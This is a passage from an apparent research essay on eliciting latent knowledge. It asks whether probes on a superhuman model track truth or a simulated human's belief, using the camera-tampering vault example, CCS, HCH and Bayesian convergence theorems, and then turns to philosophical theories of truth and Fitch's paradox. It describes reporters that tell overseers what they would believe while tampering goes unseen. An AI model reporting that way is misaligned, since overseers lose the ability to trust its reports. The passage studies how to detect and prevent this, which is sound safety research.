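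| Candidate | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 2 | Difficulty 3 | Difficulty 4 | Difficulty 5 | Difficulty 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H(2) | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| H(3) | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| H(5) | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Truth | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |

The labels rule out H(2), but H(3), H(5) and truth are tied. Adding labels of difficulty 4 rules out H(3) but leaves H(5) tied with truth. A reporter trained on the first three overseers might therefore generalize to a better overseer than any who supplied labels and still miss the hardest tampering.

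One proposed remedy is to keep each overseer's mistakes in the data and tell the model who made each label. H(5) would predict H(2)'s labels badly, because it wouldn't reproduce H(2)'s errors. But the model can learn how H(n)'s answers change with n. If researchers then ask for the millionth overseer's answers, the model has to infer what could have produced such a label, and the most likely explanation might be an error in the data.

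Someone who has memorized the answers to 1,000 labeled misconceptions, but otherwise believes what the public believes, matches all 1,000 labels. Researchers can expose him with questions that they held back. Under the earlier assumption of a 5 percent error rate, ten new misconceptions that he firmly holds favor truth over his beliefs by a factor of 19¹⁰, or about 6 trillion. Held-back questions don't help against someone who can carry out the labelers' procedures himself, because he would find those answers the same way he found the others, so the serious rivals to truth are people who share the labelers' methods.

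### When the tie matters

Two features can be tied on every labeled question and still differ elsewhere, but they don't have to differ much. Let t be the model's probability that a statement is true. Let s be the probability that a procedure would indicate "true" if the statement is true, and f the probability that it would do so if the statement is false. If a person believes whatever the procedure indicates, and the model hasn't seen the outcome, then

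B = s × t + f × (1 − t)

A good laboratory test might have s = 0.99 and f = 0.01. If the model gives a statement a probability of 0.95, its estimate of the person's belief is 0.9405 + 0.0005 = 0.941. Mistaking this belief feature for the truth feature would do little harm here, even if nobody had run the test.

The difference is large when the procedure is misleading. Suppose a plan probably removes the diamond, so t for "The diamond is in the vault" is 0.02. The camera would certainly show the diamond if it were there, but because of the tampering it would also show one with probability 0.95 if the diamond were gone. B is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.951. If researchers knew about the tampering, they could check the vault in another way, and f would fall. The tie is therefore dangerous on questions where every check people can make would mislead them in the same direction.

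### Looking for "don't know"

Burns's way around this was to compare the features on unlabeled questions that only a superhuman model could answer. He expected the feature for the model's own view to be confident on these questions and the feature for the human view to be near 0.5.

Another researcher objected that a simulated human could be confident on exactly the questions where the two features disagree. People are often confident when they think they have all the relevant information but are missing a subtle fact or have been deceived, like the guard at the monitor. Burns answered that researchers can choose questions on which people have no real opinion. The objector agreed that this might work.

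Burns's reply is stronger than it may look, because researchers don't have to run the test on questions about tampering. If they identify the right feature with questions about, say, whether an untested molecule will bind to a protein, they can use the same feature in the vault. But the test has to distinguish truth from what more than one kind of human would believe. The numbers below are illustrative.

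| Candidate | The untested molecule binds to the protein | The diamond is in the vault (after a hidden theft) |
|---|---|---|
| Truth feature | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Cautious human | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Overconfident human | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Human who asks a trusted AI when he has no opinion | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The test eliminates only the cautious human on the question about the molecule. The overconfident human passes because he doesn't doubt his theory about molecules. The best-informed human is harder to eliminate, because he agrees with the model's best estimate wherever he has no view of his own. He differs from the cautious human only in the help he receives, which is part of the index. If he can consult a reliable AI system, he will usually pass the test. Burns also recognized that a feature for what a misaligned AI system would say could be confident, and thought it might be harder to distinguish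 from the model's own beliefs.

The test also conflicts with the way CCS finds features. The confidence term in its loss penalizes a probe for outputting 0.5, so training on these questions would push a human-opinion probe away from 0.5, the output that should identify it. Researchers would have to keep the questions out of the probe's training data. They would also need questions whose correct answers the model represents, and they couldn't confirm this by checking the answers themselves.

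Another suggestion in the discussion of Burns's proposal was to test for coherence across chains of reasoning. If a feature classifies P and "if P then Q" as true, it should also classify Q as true. A superhuman model might keep its own beliefs more consistent than its simulations of other people, because removing contradictions takes computation and the model has more use for an accurate view of the real world. The test could therefore expose a simulation that the model spent little computation on, but it is less likely to expose a simulation of someone who has had time to remove their own contradictions.

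### Whether truth is simpler to read out

The other main hope is that truth is simpler than the features that resemble it. A commenter on Burns's proposal argued that these features would be a small problem if a model represented truth very simply. A linear probe seems much simpler than a calculation of which answers would look true to people. The commenter was less sure that truth would be represented this simply for things humans don't understand, because a model could have knowledge of them without a simple representation of whether an English sentence about them is true. The crucial question was whether "report the truth" is simpler than "use your knowledge to give the answer that minimizes the loss".

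The commenter thought it more likely than not, at least for some time after models surpass people. Burns put the chance at about 75 to 80 percent, though most of that depended on researchers being able to prompt the model or adjust its training so that it represents truth simply. He expected future models to represent truth much as current models represent sentiment.

The comparison with an elaborate calculation assumes that the probe itself has to simulate the human. But a model that predicts human writing may already have computed what people believe, and a linear probe could then read those beliefs as easily as it reads truth. This is plausible for a typical reader or an author, but much less so for the best-informed human, since nobody who has written anything had the outcome of every possible check. Labels can rule out ordinary readers and authors, so simplicity may be most useful against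 the best-informed human, whom labels can't rule out.

However, linearity alone is not enough to single out truth. Another commenter imagined a model that stores each fact along a separate direction, with a value of 1 for a statement and −1 for its negation. A linear probe can weight each direction by 1 or −1, and every combination of weights gives a statement and its negation opposite answers. With 3 facts there are 8 such probes, and with 100 there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. They are all equally simple, but only one matches the truth on every fact. Labeling 60 of the 100 facts would still leave 2⁴⁰ probes, about a trillion. The commenter thought this exact arrangement unlikely, but expected real models to store facts in groups, such as facts that Democrats believe and Republicans don't. Choosing the simplest probe favors truth only if the model has a general representation of truth that covers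 new subjects.

Christiano and colleagues considered several kinds of simplicity and found a possible failure for each. The most obvious kind is the length of a reporter's description. A human simulator has to include the human's whole model of the world, whereas a direct translator only needs to specify how each human concept maps onto the predictor. But the human's model stays the same size as predictors grow. If a predictor tracks individual atoms or fields, the rule for counting the people in a room may become longer than a description of how a human would count them.

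They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. Their predictor tracks every cell, while the humans see only coarse counts and think in terms of moving objects. A translator needs the exact cell pattern for each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator needs a description of how the objects behave, which grows more slowly, so the simulator is shorter if the objects are large enough.

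Computation time is a more promising measure, because the predictor has already done much of the translator's work. But looking up an answer in a network of 10¹³ variables might take longer than reasoning in a much smaller human model. A human's belief can also be settled before the truth is. In one of their examples, a robber first makes sure the camera will always show a diamond and will steal the real one only if he can do so undetected. At that point it is clear that no human will think the diamond has been stolen, but not whether it will be. A reporter under pressure to answer quickly could stop there and report that the diamond is safe.

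Comparing answers across many cases can expose a human simulator whose individual answers look plausible. Christiano and colleagues suppose that certain actions lead to hidden tampering 49 percent of the time and to a successful defense of the diamond 1 percent of the time. The humans don't know that these actions help with tampering and think each outcome has a 1 percent chance. When the diamond looks safe, which happens about half the time, they consider the two explanations equally likely. A human simulator therefore reports tampering in about 25 percent of all cases and a successful defense in another 25 percent, but almost never both. If the two events were independent, they would coincide in about 6 percent of cases. The direct translator reports tampering in 49 percent of cases, a successful defense in 1 percent and both in about 0.5 percent, as expected for independent events. A more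 sophisticated simulator could adjust its answers to remove the pattern, though this would take extra computation.

One prize-winning contest entry compared answers across a series of robbery attempts. The robber raises a screen in front of the camera, taking 1 second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up too quickly for the camera to record it. What actually happens hardly changes between the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator's answer switches from "stolen" to "safe". Researchers could penalize such jumps. The Alignment Research Center replies that the direct translator's answers could jump too if the predictor represents the world in something like sentences, where inserting the word "not" changes the activations only slightly but greatly changes what they represent.

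An actual model need not fail in any of these ways. Christiano gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that some method would work even in the worst case. Better labels may also help indirectly, because each round in the vault example replaced the simulator with one that had to reason more thoroughly or know more. The more complex the simulator, the more likely it is that truth is simpler, though the Alignment Research Center says that showing this would take a new argument.

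If the truth feature is simpler than the simulator, that advantage could outweigh some wrong labels. Suppose it makes the truth feature 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely as the simulator before anyone looks at the labels. With the same 5 percent error rate, each wrong label that the simulator's human would accept divides those odds by 19. After four such labels, the odds still favor the truth feature by about 8 to 1, but after five they favor the simulator by about 2.4 to 1. Christiano and colleagues suggest ways to keep the number of errors below such a limit, including using AI critics to point out how a labeler might be wrong and rechecking any label that has an unusually large effect on the reporter.

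### Acting without breaking the tie

Researchers may not always need to know which feature is truth. Another proposal in the discussion of Burns's ideas was to reject an action if any prominent, coherent feature classifies it as bad. In the vault example, the guard's feature would classify a plan that fools the camera as good. But as long as the model knows about the theft and the truth feature is among those checked, that feature would classify the plan as bad, and the plan would be rejected however the simulated humans' features classify it.

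The drawback is that the rule also rejects a safe plan whenever one of the simulated people wrongly distrusts it. Researchers would also have to limit which features count, because in the model with a separate direction for every fact, every plan would be flagged by at least one coherent probe and the rule would reject them all.

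## What unlimited time and further evidence would add

The argument for the tie required a person who knows the outcome of every check people could carry out. An idealized human seems the obvious candidate. Unlimited time is only one of the things this person might gain, and it settles fewer questions than one might expect.

### Four ways to enlarge a person

The index lists evidence, time, help and concepts, and each can grow while the others stay the same.

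| What the person gains | A question it can settle | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| More time with the same evidence | Whether digit number 10¹⁰⁰ of π is even | How strongly a coin favors heads, after ten tosses |
| More evidence | How strongly the coin favors heads, after a million tosses | Whether Caesar had an even number of hairs when he died |
| More helpers | Whether a proof is correct, if it has more cases than one person could check in a lifetime | Anything on which the helpers have no evidence either |
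| New concepts | Whether bacteria cause ulcers, for someone who has the medical data but had never heard of bacteria | Which of two explanations is right, if the evidence fits both equally well |

In practice these gains are mixed together. A hundred assistants who each check part of a proof save the person time, but an assistant who reports an experiment gives him evidence, and one who teaches him biology gives him concepts.

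### What time alone can settle

Someone who thinks longer about the same evidence can work out only what follows from it. That includes the distant digit of π, which follows from the definition of π.

A coin is different. Suppose it lands heads with a fixed but unknown probability p, and someone has seen 7 heads in 10 tosses. Before the tosses he had a uniform prior, meaning that he considered every value of p equally likely. Bayes' rule multiplies this prior by the probability of what he saw, so his probability density for p is now proportional to

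p⁷ × (1 − p)³

After k heads in n tosses, he assigns a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next toss. The table compares his conclusions with those he would reach after a thousand tosses with the same share of heads.

| | 7 heads in 10 tosses | 700 heads in 1,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of heads on the next toss | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Range that contains p with probability 0.95 | 0.39 to 0.89 | 0.67 to 0.73 |
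| Probability that the coin favors tails | 0.11 | Less than 10⁻³⁰ |

No amount of thinking would change the numbers in the first column, because they already follow from ten tosses and a uniform prior. He might remember that most coins are nearly fair and switch to a different prior, but he would then be using evidence he already had about other coins. To get to the second column, he needs 990 more tosses.

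So on questions like this, an idealized human who gains time but no new evidence stays uncertain, though he calculates his probabilities well. A real person might not get even that far, since people who think about something for years also make mistakes and become attached to them.

### Convergence to the truth

Suppose a perfect Bayesian reasoner starts with a prior over all the possibilities and updates it by Bayes' rule. Whether more evidence would lead him to the truth is then a mathematical question. Put informally, Gaifman and Snir (1982) proved in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* that if the evidence would eventually distinguish any two ways the world could be, the reasoner is certain in advance that he will come to believe every truth and reject every falsehood he can express.

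To state the result exactly, we need a formal language that contains arithmetic and some statements about observable facts. A "world" settles every statement in the language. The reasoner tests a list of statements one by one, and the list is separating if any two different worlds disagree about at least one statement on it. Let Eₙ(w) be the results of the first n tests in world w. Then for every hypothesis H,

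Pr(H | Eₙ(w)) → 1 if H is true in w, and → 0 if H is false in w

as n grows, for every w in some set of worlds whose prior probability is 1. The result still holds if the reasoner chooses each test in light of earlier results. If the tests separate only some worlds, it holds for the hypotheses whose truth depends on differences that the tests can detect.

This reasoner would gain nothing from more time. Gaifman and Snir use a definition of a prior that gives every truth of arithmetic a probability of 1, so he knows the distant digits of π before he has observed anything. Their theorem describes what evidence adds for someone who has no reasoning left to do.

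It also doesn't specify how much evidence he needs. Gaifman and Snir point out that nobody can estimate the length of "the long run" without further assumptions. They call the result an "inner" justification, because the probability of 1 comes from the same prior whose success is in question.

### The merging of opinions

Two people might both expect to reach the truth and still disagree. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that people who watch the same events will eventually make nearly the same predictions, provided they agree on what events are possible, which is how *The Role of Absolute Continuity in “Merging of Opinions” and “Rational Learning”* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) states the condition.

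QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture with simulations, gives the exact theorem. Let P and Q be two people's probabilities for an endless sequence of observations, and suppose that every event with probability 0 under P also has probability 0 under Q. Let dₙ be the largest difference between their probabilities, after n observations, for any event in the whole future of the sequence. Then dₙ → 0 with probability 1 under Q. If the converse of the assumption also holds, then dₙ → 0 with probability 1 under P too.

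In the lecture's main example, a skeptic expects a coin to land heads 11 percent of the time and an optimist expects 89 percent, but neither rules out any range of values in between. The simulated coin lands heads with probability 0.65. After 600 tosses their predictions for the next toss differ by only about 1 percentage point, while dₙ has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. The gap in dₙ is larger because it covers events far in the future, such as the exact share of heads in the next million tosses. (Strictly, the theorem does not cover this coin, since both people give probability zero to a long-run share of exactly 0.65. A different theorem guarantees that they merge.)

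Vovk (2023), in *Convergence of opinions*, proved a version that does not use a prior probability to measure how often merging occurs. Either the two forecasts converge, or at least one forecaster is discredited. Roughly, a forecaster is discredited if someone could become infinitely rich by betting against him at his own odds while risking no more than a fixed stake.

### When the conditions fail

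The first condition is that the reasoner must not have ruled out the truth beforehand. Suppose someone is certain that a coin lands heads one time in three, and he then sees 700 heads in 1,000 tosses. Those tosses are about 10¹²¹ times more probable if p is 0.7 than if it is one third. That would overwhelm a prior of one in a million, but his certainty gave 0.7 a prior of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise.

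No definable prior fully satisfies this condition. Gaifman and Snir show that a prior which rules out fewer hypotheses has to be more complex, and that for any definable prior there is a more complex one that rules out less. A hypothesis that requires a new concept is a different problem, because the reasoner's language can't express it. The theorem assumes a fixed language, so it doesn't cover a person who learns what a bacterium is while still gathering evidence.

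Giving positive probability to every range of hypotheses around the truth is enough to eventually learn a coin's bias, but it is not enough for some processes with infinitely many possible outcomes. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) reviews results by the statistician David Freedman showing that a reasoner can meet this condition and still become more and more confident in a particular falsehood.

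The evidence must also distinguish between the hypotheses. Belot gives the example of someone who hears only the results of coin tosses and has to work out which way the coin is biased and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. If he starts out thinking a nickel is twice as likely as a dime, he will still think so after a billion tosses, because every result is as likely with a nickel as with a dime.

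The guard at the vault has the same problem. If a fake camera feed looks exactly like a real one, he could watch it for another ten years without learning whether the diamond is there. He needs a different kind of evidence, such as a look inside the vault. An index that includes "more evidence" therefore has to specify what kind.

The last condition, that the two priors agree on what is impossible, fails in another of QuantEcon's examples. One person is certain that p is 0.30, and another that it is 0.75. Even if they see the same tosses forever, their predictions for the next toss always differ by 0.45, and dₙ stays at 1 because each expects a long-run share of heads that the other considers impossible. If p is 0.75, the second person is right from the start but never persuades the first.

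These failures can keep the flat-Earther from ever agreeing with the physicist. If he gives some probability to a round Earth, and expects surveyors' readings to depend on the Earth's shape, enough readings will convince him that it is round. But if he believes that conspirators adjust every instrument to show exactly what it would show on a round Earth, his hypothesis and the physicist's predict the same readings, so no number of readings will change how strongly he prefers one to the other.

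### Belot's objection

Since the theorem gives success a probability of 1 by the reasoner's own prior, the reasoner has to be certain that he will succeed. Belot considers this a defect in the Bayesian account of rationality, because it requires the same certainty on problems that are much too hard. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.)

His main example is an endless sequence of zeros and ones that someone reveals one digit at a time. The question is whether the sequence eventually repeats the same block forever, as the binary digits of a rational number do. Any finite string of digits could begin a repeating sequence or a non-repeating one.

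Suppose a reasoner gives a probability of 0.5 to the digits coming from a fair coin and spreads the other 0.5 over all the repeating sequences, with 0.05 on the sequence that is all zeros. A fair coin produces ten zeros in a row with a probability of about 0.001, so after seeing them he is at least 99 percent sure that the sequence repeats. An opponent can then show him irregular digits until his probability of repetition falls below one half, follow some repeating pattern until it rises above one half, and alternate like this forever, so that he never settles on an answer.

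Belot calls a prior open-minded if no finite string of digits could make a reasoner who holds it settle the question for good. Every open-minded prior fails in this way on a very large set of sequences. The set is large in the sense that if two players build a sequence by taking turns adding blocks of digits, the second can make the reasoner change his mind infinitely often, whatever the first does. Yet the reasoner gives this set a probability of zero.

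He can't avoid failure by choosing a better prior. A closed-minded reasoner, who is certain that the digits come from a fair coin, fails on every repeating sequence, and Belot shows that every prior fails on infinitely many sequences. If the reasoner adjusts his prior to handle some of them, the new prior fails on others.

Several philosophers and statisticians have replied. Elga replies in *Bayesian Humility* (2016) that the objection works only against Bayesians who accept countable additivity, the rule that the probability of one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities. Picking a whole number at random, with every number equally likely, would break the rule, because each number would have a probability of zero but the probability of picking some number would be one. The convergence theorem depends on the rule, so Bayesians who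 give it up may doubt that they will succeed.

Gong and colleagues object in *Deceptive Credences* (2020) that the modest probabilities in Elga's reply, and in a later one by Nielsen and Stewart, allow a reasoner to become certain of a false hypothesis as the evidence accumulates. A reasoner who changes his mind forever at least avoids that error.

*Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (Kadane, Schervish and colleagues) rejects Belot's way of measuring which sequences are typical, arguing that it would itself require extreme opinions, for instance about the long-run frequency of heads. The paper counts scientists as modest if new facts can resolve their disputes, and uses the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to explain how this happens.

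Huttegger's reply, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, is the most relevant to trusted labels. He argues that most of the worry disappears if we treat convergence as a claim about learning from a large but finite number of observations. People supply labels after finitely many observations, and a finite check can settle most of the questions they label, such as whether a bar weighs more than 12 kilograms. Belot's example needs a question about an infinite sequence that no finite check can settle, so his objection gives little reason to think an idealized human would mislabel a question like the one about the bar. The objection matters more for universal laws, which any finite set of observations leaves open.

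Belot's argument exposes a common misuse of the theorems. A reasoner's certainty that he will find the truth is a fact about his prior, so it isn't independent evidence that an idealized human would find it.

### A human who consults copies of himself

People do not have priors over every possible world, and they get tired, forget things and die. So to specify what a person would believe after unlimited thought, we have to say how their thinking would continue.

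Christiano's answer is a setup called HCH, which stands for "humans consulting HCH". It is part of his research on making very capable AI systems safe. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* explains that research, and he has no major disagreements with the explanation. In HCH, a person, say Hugh, has an hour to answer a question and can put smaller questions to a machine. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he had an hour and the same machine. In effect, Hugh consults copies of himself, who consult further copies.

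If each copy asks ten questions, down to five levels below the first Hugh, the tree contains 111,111 copies. Together they do about 55 working years of thinking, although none of them thinks for more than an hour. A sum with 10¹⁰⁰ terms would need about 100 levels. The definition of HCH sets no limit on the depth of the tree, so it can describe unlimited deliberation without having to imagine a person who lives forever.

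HCH adds time by adding helpers. It adds no evidence unless the copies can look things up or run experiments. Without those abilities, a perfect tree of Hughs that had seen ten flips of the coin would still give heads a probability of 0.67. It is less clear whether HCH adds concepts. A copy who needs quantum mechanics has to learn it within his hour or split his question into parts that don't require it, and some problems may not split that way.

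Errors are a more basic problem. Suppose each copy makes a mistake once in 10,000 questions, and any mistake spoils the final answer. The chance that all 111,111 copies are right is 0.9999¹¹¹¹¹¹, or about 1 in 67,000. Hugh could ask three copies each question and take the majority answer. If they err independently, the majority is wrong only about 3 times in 100 million, and the chance that any majority in the tree is wrong falls to about 0.3 percent.

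This works for careless mistakes, but copies of the same person also share misconceptions. If Hugh falls for a bad argument, three copies of him probably will too. A larger tree may even make this worse, because the more arguments it examines, the more likely it is to include one that is wrong but persuades Hugh. A tree of flat-Earthers might calculate very reliably and still distrust surveyors' evidence that the Earth is round.

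Most of the debate about HCH concerns whether it would act in people's interests. In the discussion of *Problems with Amplification Distillation*, a critique of Christiano's approach, one commenter who had worked on the approach conceded that building a system from humans doesn't guarantee this, though it may help. The same seems true of accuracy. HCH gives "what Hugh would believe after unlimited thought" a fairly exact meaning, but the beliefs it specifies may be false even on questions that Hugh's evidence settles.

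### Fully informed selves

Philosophers have examined a similar idealization in ethics. On one theory, what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she were fully informed about the lives open to her. Two well-known criticisms of this theory are about whether "she, fully informed" refers to a definite person.

David Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that reading about a life is not enough to know what it is like, so a fully informed person would have to experience many lives first-hand. But having some of these experiences makes others impossible. Part of living a traditional Amish life may be not knowing what the alternatives are like, and someone who has already lived several of them can't experience that. If the fully informed person lives the lives one after another, each also affects how she experiences the next, so her final preferences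 may depend on the order. Sobel considers giving her amnesia between lives and restoring all her memories at the end, but he doubts that this would produce a single authoritative point of view.

Connie Rosati argues in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that what someone can notice and appreciate depends on her character traits, and that appreciating different lives takes traits no one could combine. To appreciate all those lives, she would have to change so much that it is unclear whether she would still be one person with one perspective, or why her preferences should count for the woman she used to be.

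The need for first-hand experience mostly does not carry over to factual belief. A person can find out where the diamond is without knowing what it is like to be ignorant of its location. The exceptions are questions about experience itself, such as whether one illness is more painful than another.

The order of learning matters for real people, though not for a perfect Bayesian. The expression p⁷ × (1 − p)³ is the same whether the seven heads come first, last or mixed with the tails. But a person who reads a flat-Earth book before meeting any surveyors may learn to distrust them and stop asking for their readings. If he met the surveyors first, he might dismiss the book. Gaifman and Snir's theorem allows earlier results to influence which test comes next, but only if the tests still separate the hypotheses. Someone who has stopped asking surveyors for readings no longer runs the tests that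 would correct him.

If two orders of learning leave a person with different beliefs about a diamond, someone can open the vault and check. In the ethical case, where the orders leave a person with different preferences, the theory has no further fact to show which preferences are right. The dependence on order matters most for questions that can't be checked, and on those questions labels also can't be used to distinguish what the idealized human would believe from what is true.

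Rosati's worry about personal identity changes in a similar way. For a factual question, it hardly matters whether the flat-Earther who has learned all of physics is still the same man, as long as the description gives a definite answer. But if 60 percent of the ways he might learn would make him certain that a statement is true, and the rest would make him certain that it is false, B for "the idealized flat-Earther" is 0.6, an average over many possible people. To get a definite candidate, we would have to add the order of learning to the index.

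If the evidence is good enough that people reach the same belief whatever order they see it in, their starting beliefs stop mattering too. The idealized flat-Earther and the idealized physicist are then a single candidate on that question, and we no longer need to specify whose belief we mean. With weaker evidence, there are at least as many idealized humans as there are starting points that still lead to different beliefs.

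## Whether truth is what ideal inquiry would settle on

Suppose the evidence is so good that the flat-Earther, the physicist and everyone else end up with the same belief. Their agreement doesn't guarantee that the belief is true, and there may be truths on which they all remain undecided. "The best-informed human converges on the truth" therefore combines two claims about an idealized human and a statement P:

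- Coverage: if P is true, he would believe P.
- Correctness: if he would believe P, then P is true.

Correctness and coverage can each hold without the other. Someone so cautious that he believes only that he exists is correct but has almost no coverage. Someone who believes every statement he hears, along with its negation, has perfect coverage but is wrong half the time. An idealized human's beliefs match the truth on every question only if both claims hold. The convergence theorems don't show that both hold in general, because they assume evidence that distinguishes the possibilities, and in the hard cases no such evidence exists.

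### Peirce, Putnam and Wright on truth

Some philosophers have thought that coverage and correctness follow from what "true" means. Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, defined truth in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878) as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". His example is people who measure the speed of light in different ways, some from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons and others with laboratory apparatus. Their results differ at first but converge as each improves his method. Peirce allows that people can agree on something that isn't true. Humanity might accept an arbitrary claim until humans died out, but if another species then investigated the question for long enough, it would still arrive at the true opinion.

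For Peirce, then, it doesn't matter whose inquiry it is. The philosopher Hilary Putnam disagreed. According to *Truth and Reality*, he rejected the idea of a convergence that would include humans, extraterrestrials and robots.

Inquiry often stops before it settles a question, so the definition has to concern what people would conclude if they went on. Another passage in Peirce's essay raises a problem for this. He imagines a diamond that forms inside soft cotton and burns up before anything touches it. He says it wouldn't be false to call the diamond soft, because there is no fact about what would have happened in a test that nobody ran. If so, there is also no fact about what inquirers would have concluded if they had continued. According to Atkins's *Peirce on Truth as the Predestinate Opinion* (2018), Peirce later described truth as what people would believe if they could figure out the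 right method of inquiry. That definition, like any definition of what an idealized human would believe, works only if there are facts about inquiries that nobody carries out.

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam proposed that a statement is true if it would be justified under ideal conditions for finding out. He compared these conditions to a frictionless surface, which nobody can actually produce. Many readers thought he had a single set of conditions in mind for all questions. Wright (2000), in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, argues that they misread him, and distinguishes two definitions:

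- Peircean: P is true if and only if people who had reached the ideal limit of all inquiry would believe P.
- Putnamian: P is true if and only if people in good enough conditions for judging P would believe P.

Wright doubts that Peirce clearly held the view now named after him. Putnam's good enough conditions for judging "There is a chair in my study" are being in the study in daylight, sober and with good eyesight, and looking.

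Putnam's logical reason for rejecting a single ideal limit was that verifying one statement can make it impossible to verify another. For example, if a blood sample is large enough for only one of two tests, nobody can learn both results. The argument for the tie assumed that one human could know the outcome of every check, and this is another reason to doubt that assumption. But the labelers can't run both tests on the sample either, so the tie remains.

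In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), Crispin Wright proposes a notion, superassertibility, that doesn't need an ideal limit. As Misak (2026) explains in *Reclaiming Pluralism from the Truth Pluralist*, a belief is superassertible if our own standards justify it and the justification would survive any scrutiny of its origins and any improvement in our information. A glance into the study could make "There is a chair in my study" superassertible, as long as nothing anyone could learn would undermine it. Wright tries to prove that superassertibility behaves like truth, meaning that P is superassertible exactly when P. Smith argues in *Superassertibility and the equivalence schema* that his proof needs a premise he hasn't properly motivated.

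Realists hold that truth and ideal belief can differ. Wright's *Realism, Antirealism, Irrealism, Quasi-Realism* describes realism as combining a modest view, that the facts don't depend on what anyone believes, with a presumptuous one, that people can nevertheless discover many of them. A realist can therefore agree that ideal inquirers would be right about almost everything they could check, while still thinking that a theory could pass every possible test and be false.

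### Facts that nobody can recover

Truths that the surviving evidence doesn't settle are a problem for coverage. If Caesar had an even number of hairs when he died, a person with all that evidence would still not believe it, because they would give it a probability of 0.5.

Peirce anticipated this objection, asking what he should say about "minute facts of history, forgotten never to be recovered". He replied that we have no business assuming that a clear question would remain unanswered after enough investigation. His example was that only a few years earlier, nobody would have expected to learn what the stars are made of. But the stars were still there to examine, whereas any light still travelling from Caesar's head is now more than 2,000 light years away, and nobody can overtake it.

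A more modest reading treats Peirce's claim as a hope that guides inquiry. The text that Wright quotes calls the convergence of opinion a "great law", but another version of the essay calls it a "great hope". Misak's account of Peirce also emphasizes that inquirers aim at beliefs that no further investigation or argument would overturn. A historian who wants to know who planned Caesar's murder has to hope that she can find out, or there would be little point in looking. Her hope doesn't mean that every question about Caesar has an answer she could find, so on this reading Peirce's claim doesn't support coverage.

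Coverage could also hold if there were no truth about Caesar's hairs for the idealized human to miss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* explains that, on Michael Dummett's account, realists accept bivalence, the principle that every meaningful statement is either true or false (vague ones aside). Its example is whether Caesar's heart skipped a beat as he crossed the Rubicon. Wright points out that someone who thinks truth requires knowability has no reason to accept bivalence for such statements. On that view, we can't assume that "The number of Caesar's hairs was even" is true or false unless something guarantees that people could find out.

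This implies, oddly, that a statement can stop being true when the evidence for it is destroyed. Suppose a servant counted Caesar's hairs, wrote down an even number and died, and the note later burned. While the note existed, "It was even" was true and anyone could have checked it. Burning the note changed nothing about Caesar, so it is hard to see how it could have made the statement any less true.

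A defender of Putnam's definition can avoid this consequence by saying that good enough conditions for judging the statement would be standing next to Caesar's body in 44 BC and counting. The definition then covers the statement, but only by giving the idealized human evidence that no longer exists. If we keep adding evidence, we eventually describe someone who knows everything, and it becomes trivial that he would believe every truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) makes a similar point about knowability. The interesting views lie between equating truth with what God would know, which explains nothing, and equating it with what people actually know, which ignores how much they have yet to discover.

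Putnam eventually gave up the attempt. By 1994 he accepted that "Lizzie Borden killed her parents with an axe" might be true even if nobody could ever establish it. A jury acquitted her in 1893 of murdering her father and stepmother. If the sentence is true, he wrote, it is true simply because she killed them, and it is common sense that some killers escape detection.

### Fitch's paradox

Lost facts count against coverage only if we already accept that there are truths about them. In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published a proof that seems to refute coverage with much weaker assumptions. An anonymous referee, identified in 2005 as Alonzo Church, had sent him the argument in 1945. Fitch was analyzing value. On his theory, something is valuable to a person if knowing some truth would make her desire it, which resembles the full-information theories of what is good for someone. Truths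 that nobody could know caused trouble for Fitch's theory.

The proof concerns the claim that every truth could be known, meaning that some person could know it at some time, past, present or future. Let p be a truth that nobody ever knows, such as "Caesar had an even number of hairs when he died", if that is true.

1. By assumption, p is true and nobody ever knows p.
2. If somebody could know any truth, then somebody could know this one: "p, and nobody ever knows p."
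3. Anyone who knew that would know both parts of it, so she would know p.
4. People can know only what is true, so the second part would be true as well, and nobody would ever know p.
5. She would then both know p and not know it. This is impossible, so nobody could know the statement in step 2.
6. Therefore, if somebody could know any truth, there is no truth that nobody ever knows.

In symbols, with K for "somebody at some time knows that" and ◇ for "it is possible that", the result is

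if p → ◇Kp for every p, then p → Kp for every p

The conclusion is absurd, since nobody thinks anyone will ever know every truth about Caesar's hair. The claim that every truth is knowable therefore seems false.

The argument also works for a suitably careful believer. Someone can believe "p, and nobody ever believes p", but believing it makes the second part false. An idealized human who understood this would never believe the statement, even when it was true.

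The proof only rules out knowing p together with the fact that nobody knows p. Somebody could still have known p itself by counting the hairs. The combined statement could never appear among trusted labels, because anybody with grounds to label it "true" would make it false. Fitch's paradox therefore refutes unrestricted coverage, but it doesn't help researchers tell a truth feature from a model of what ideal inquiry would settle on.

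### Ways to escape the paradox

Neil Tennant restricts the principle to statements that somebody could know without contradiction, which he calls Cartesian. "Caesar had an even number of hairs" is Cartesian, but Fitch's statement, "p, and nobody ever knows p", is not. Michael Hand and Jonathan Kvanvig object that the only reason for the restriction is to avoid the paradox. Tennant replies that philosophers often restrict principles, and that realists and their opponents disagree about whether the world can make a truth unknowable, whereas Fitch's statement is unknowable for purely logical reasons.

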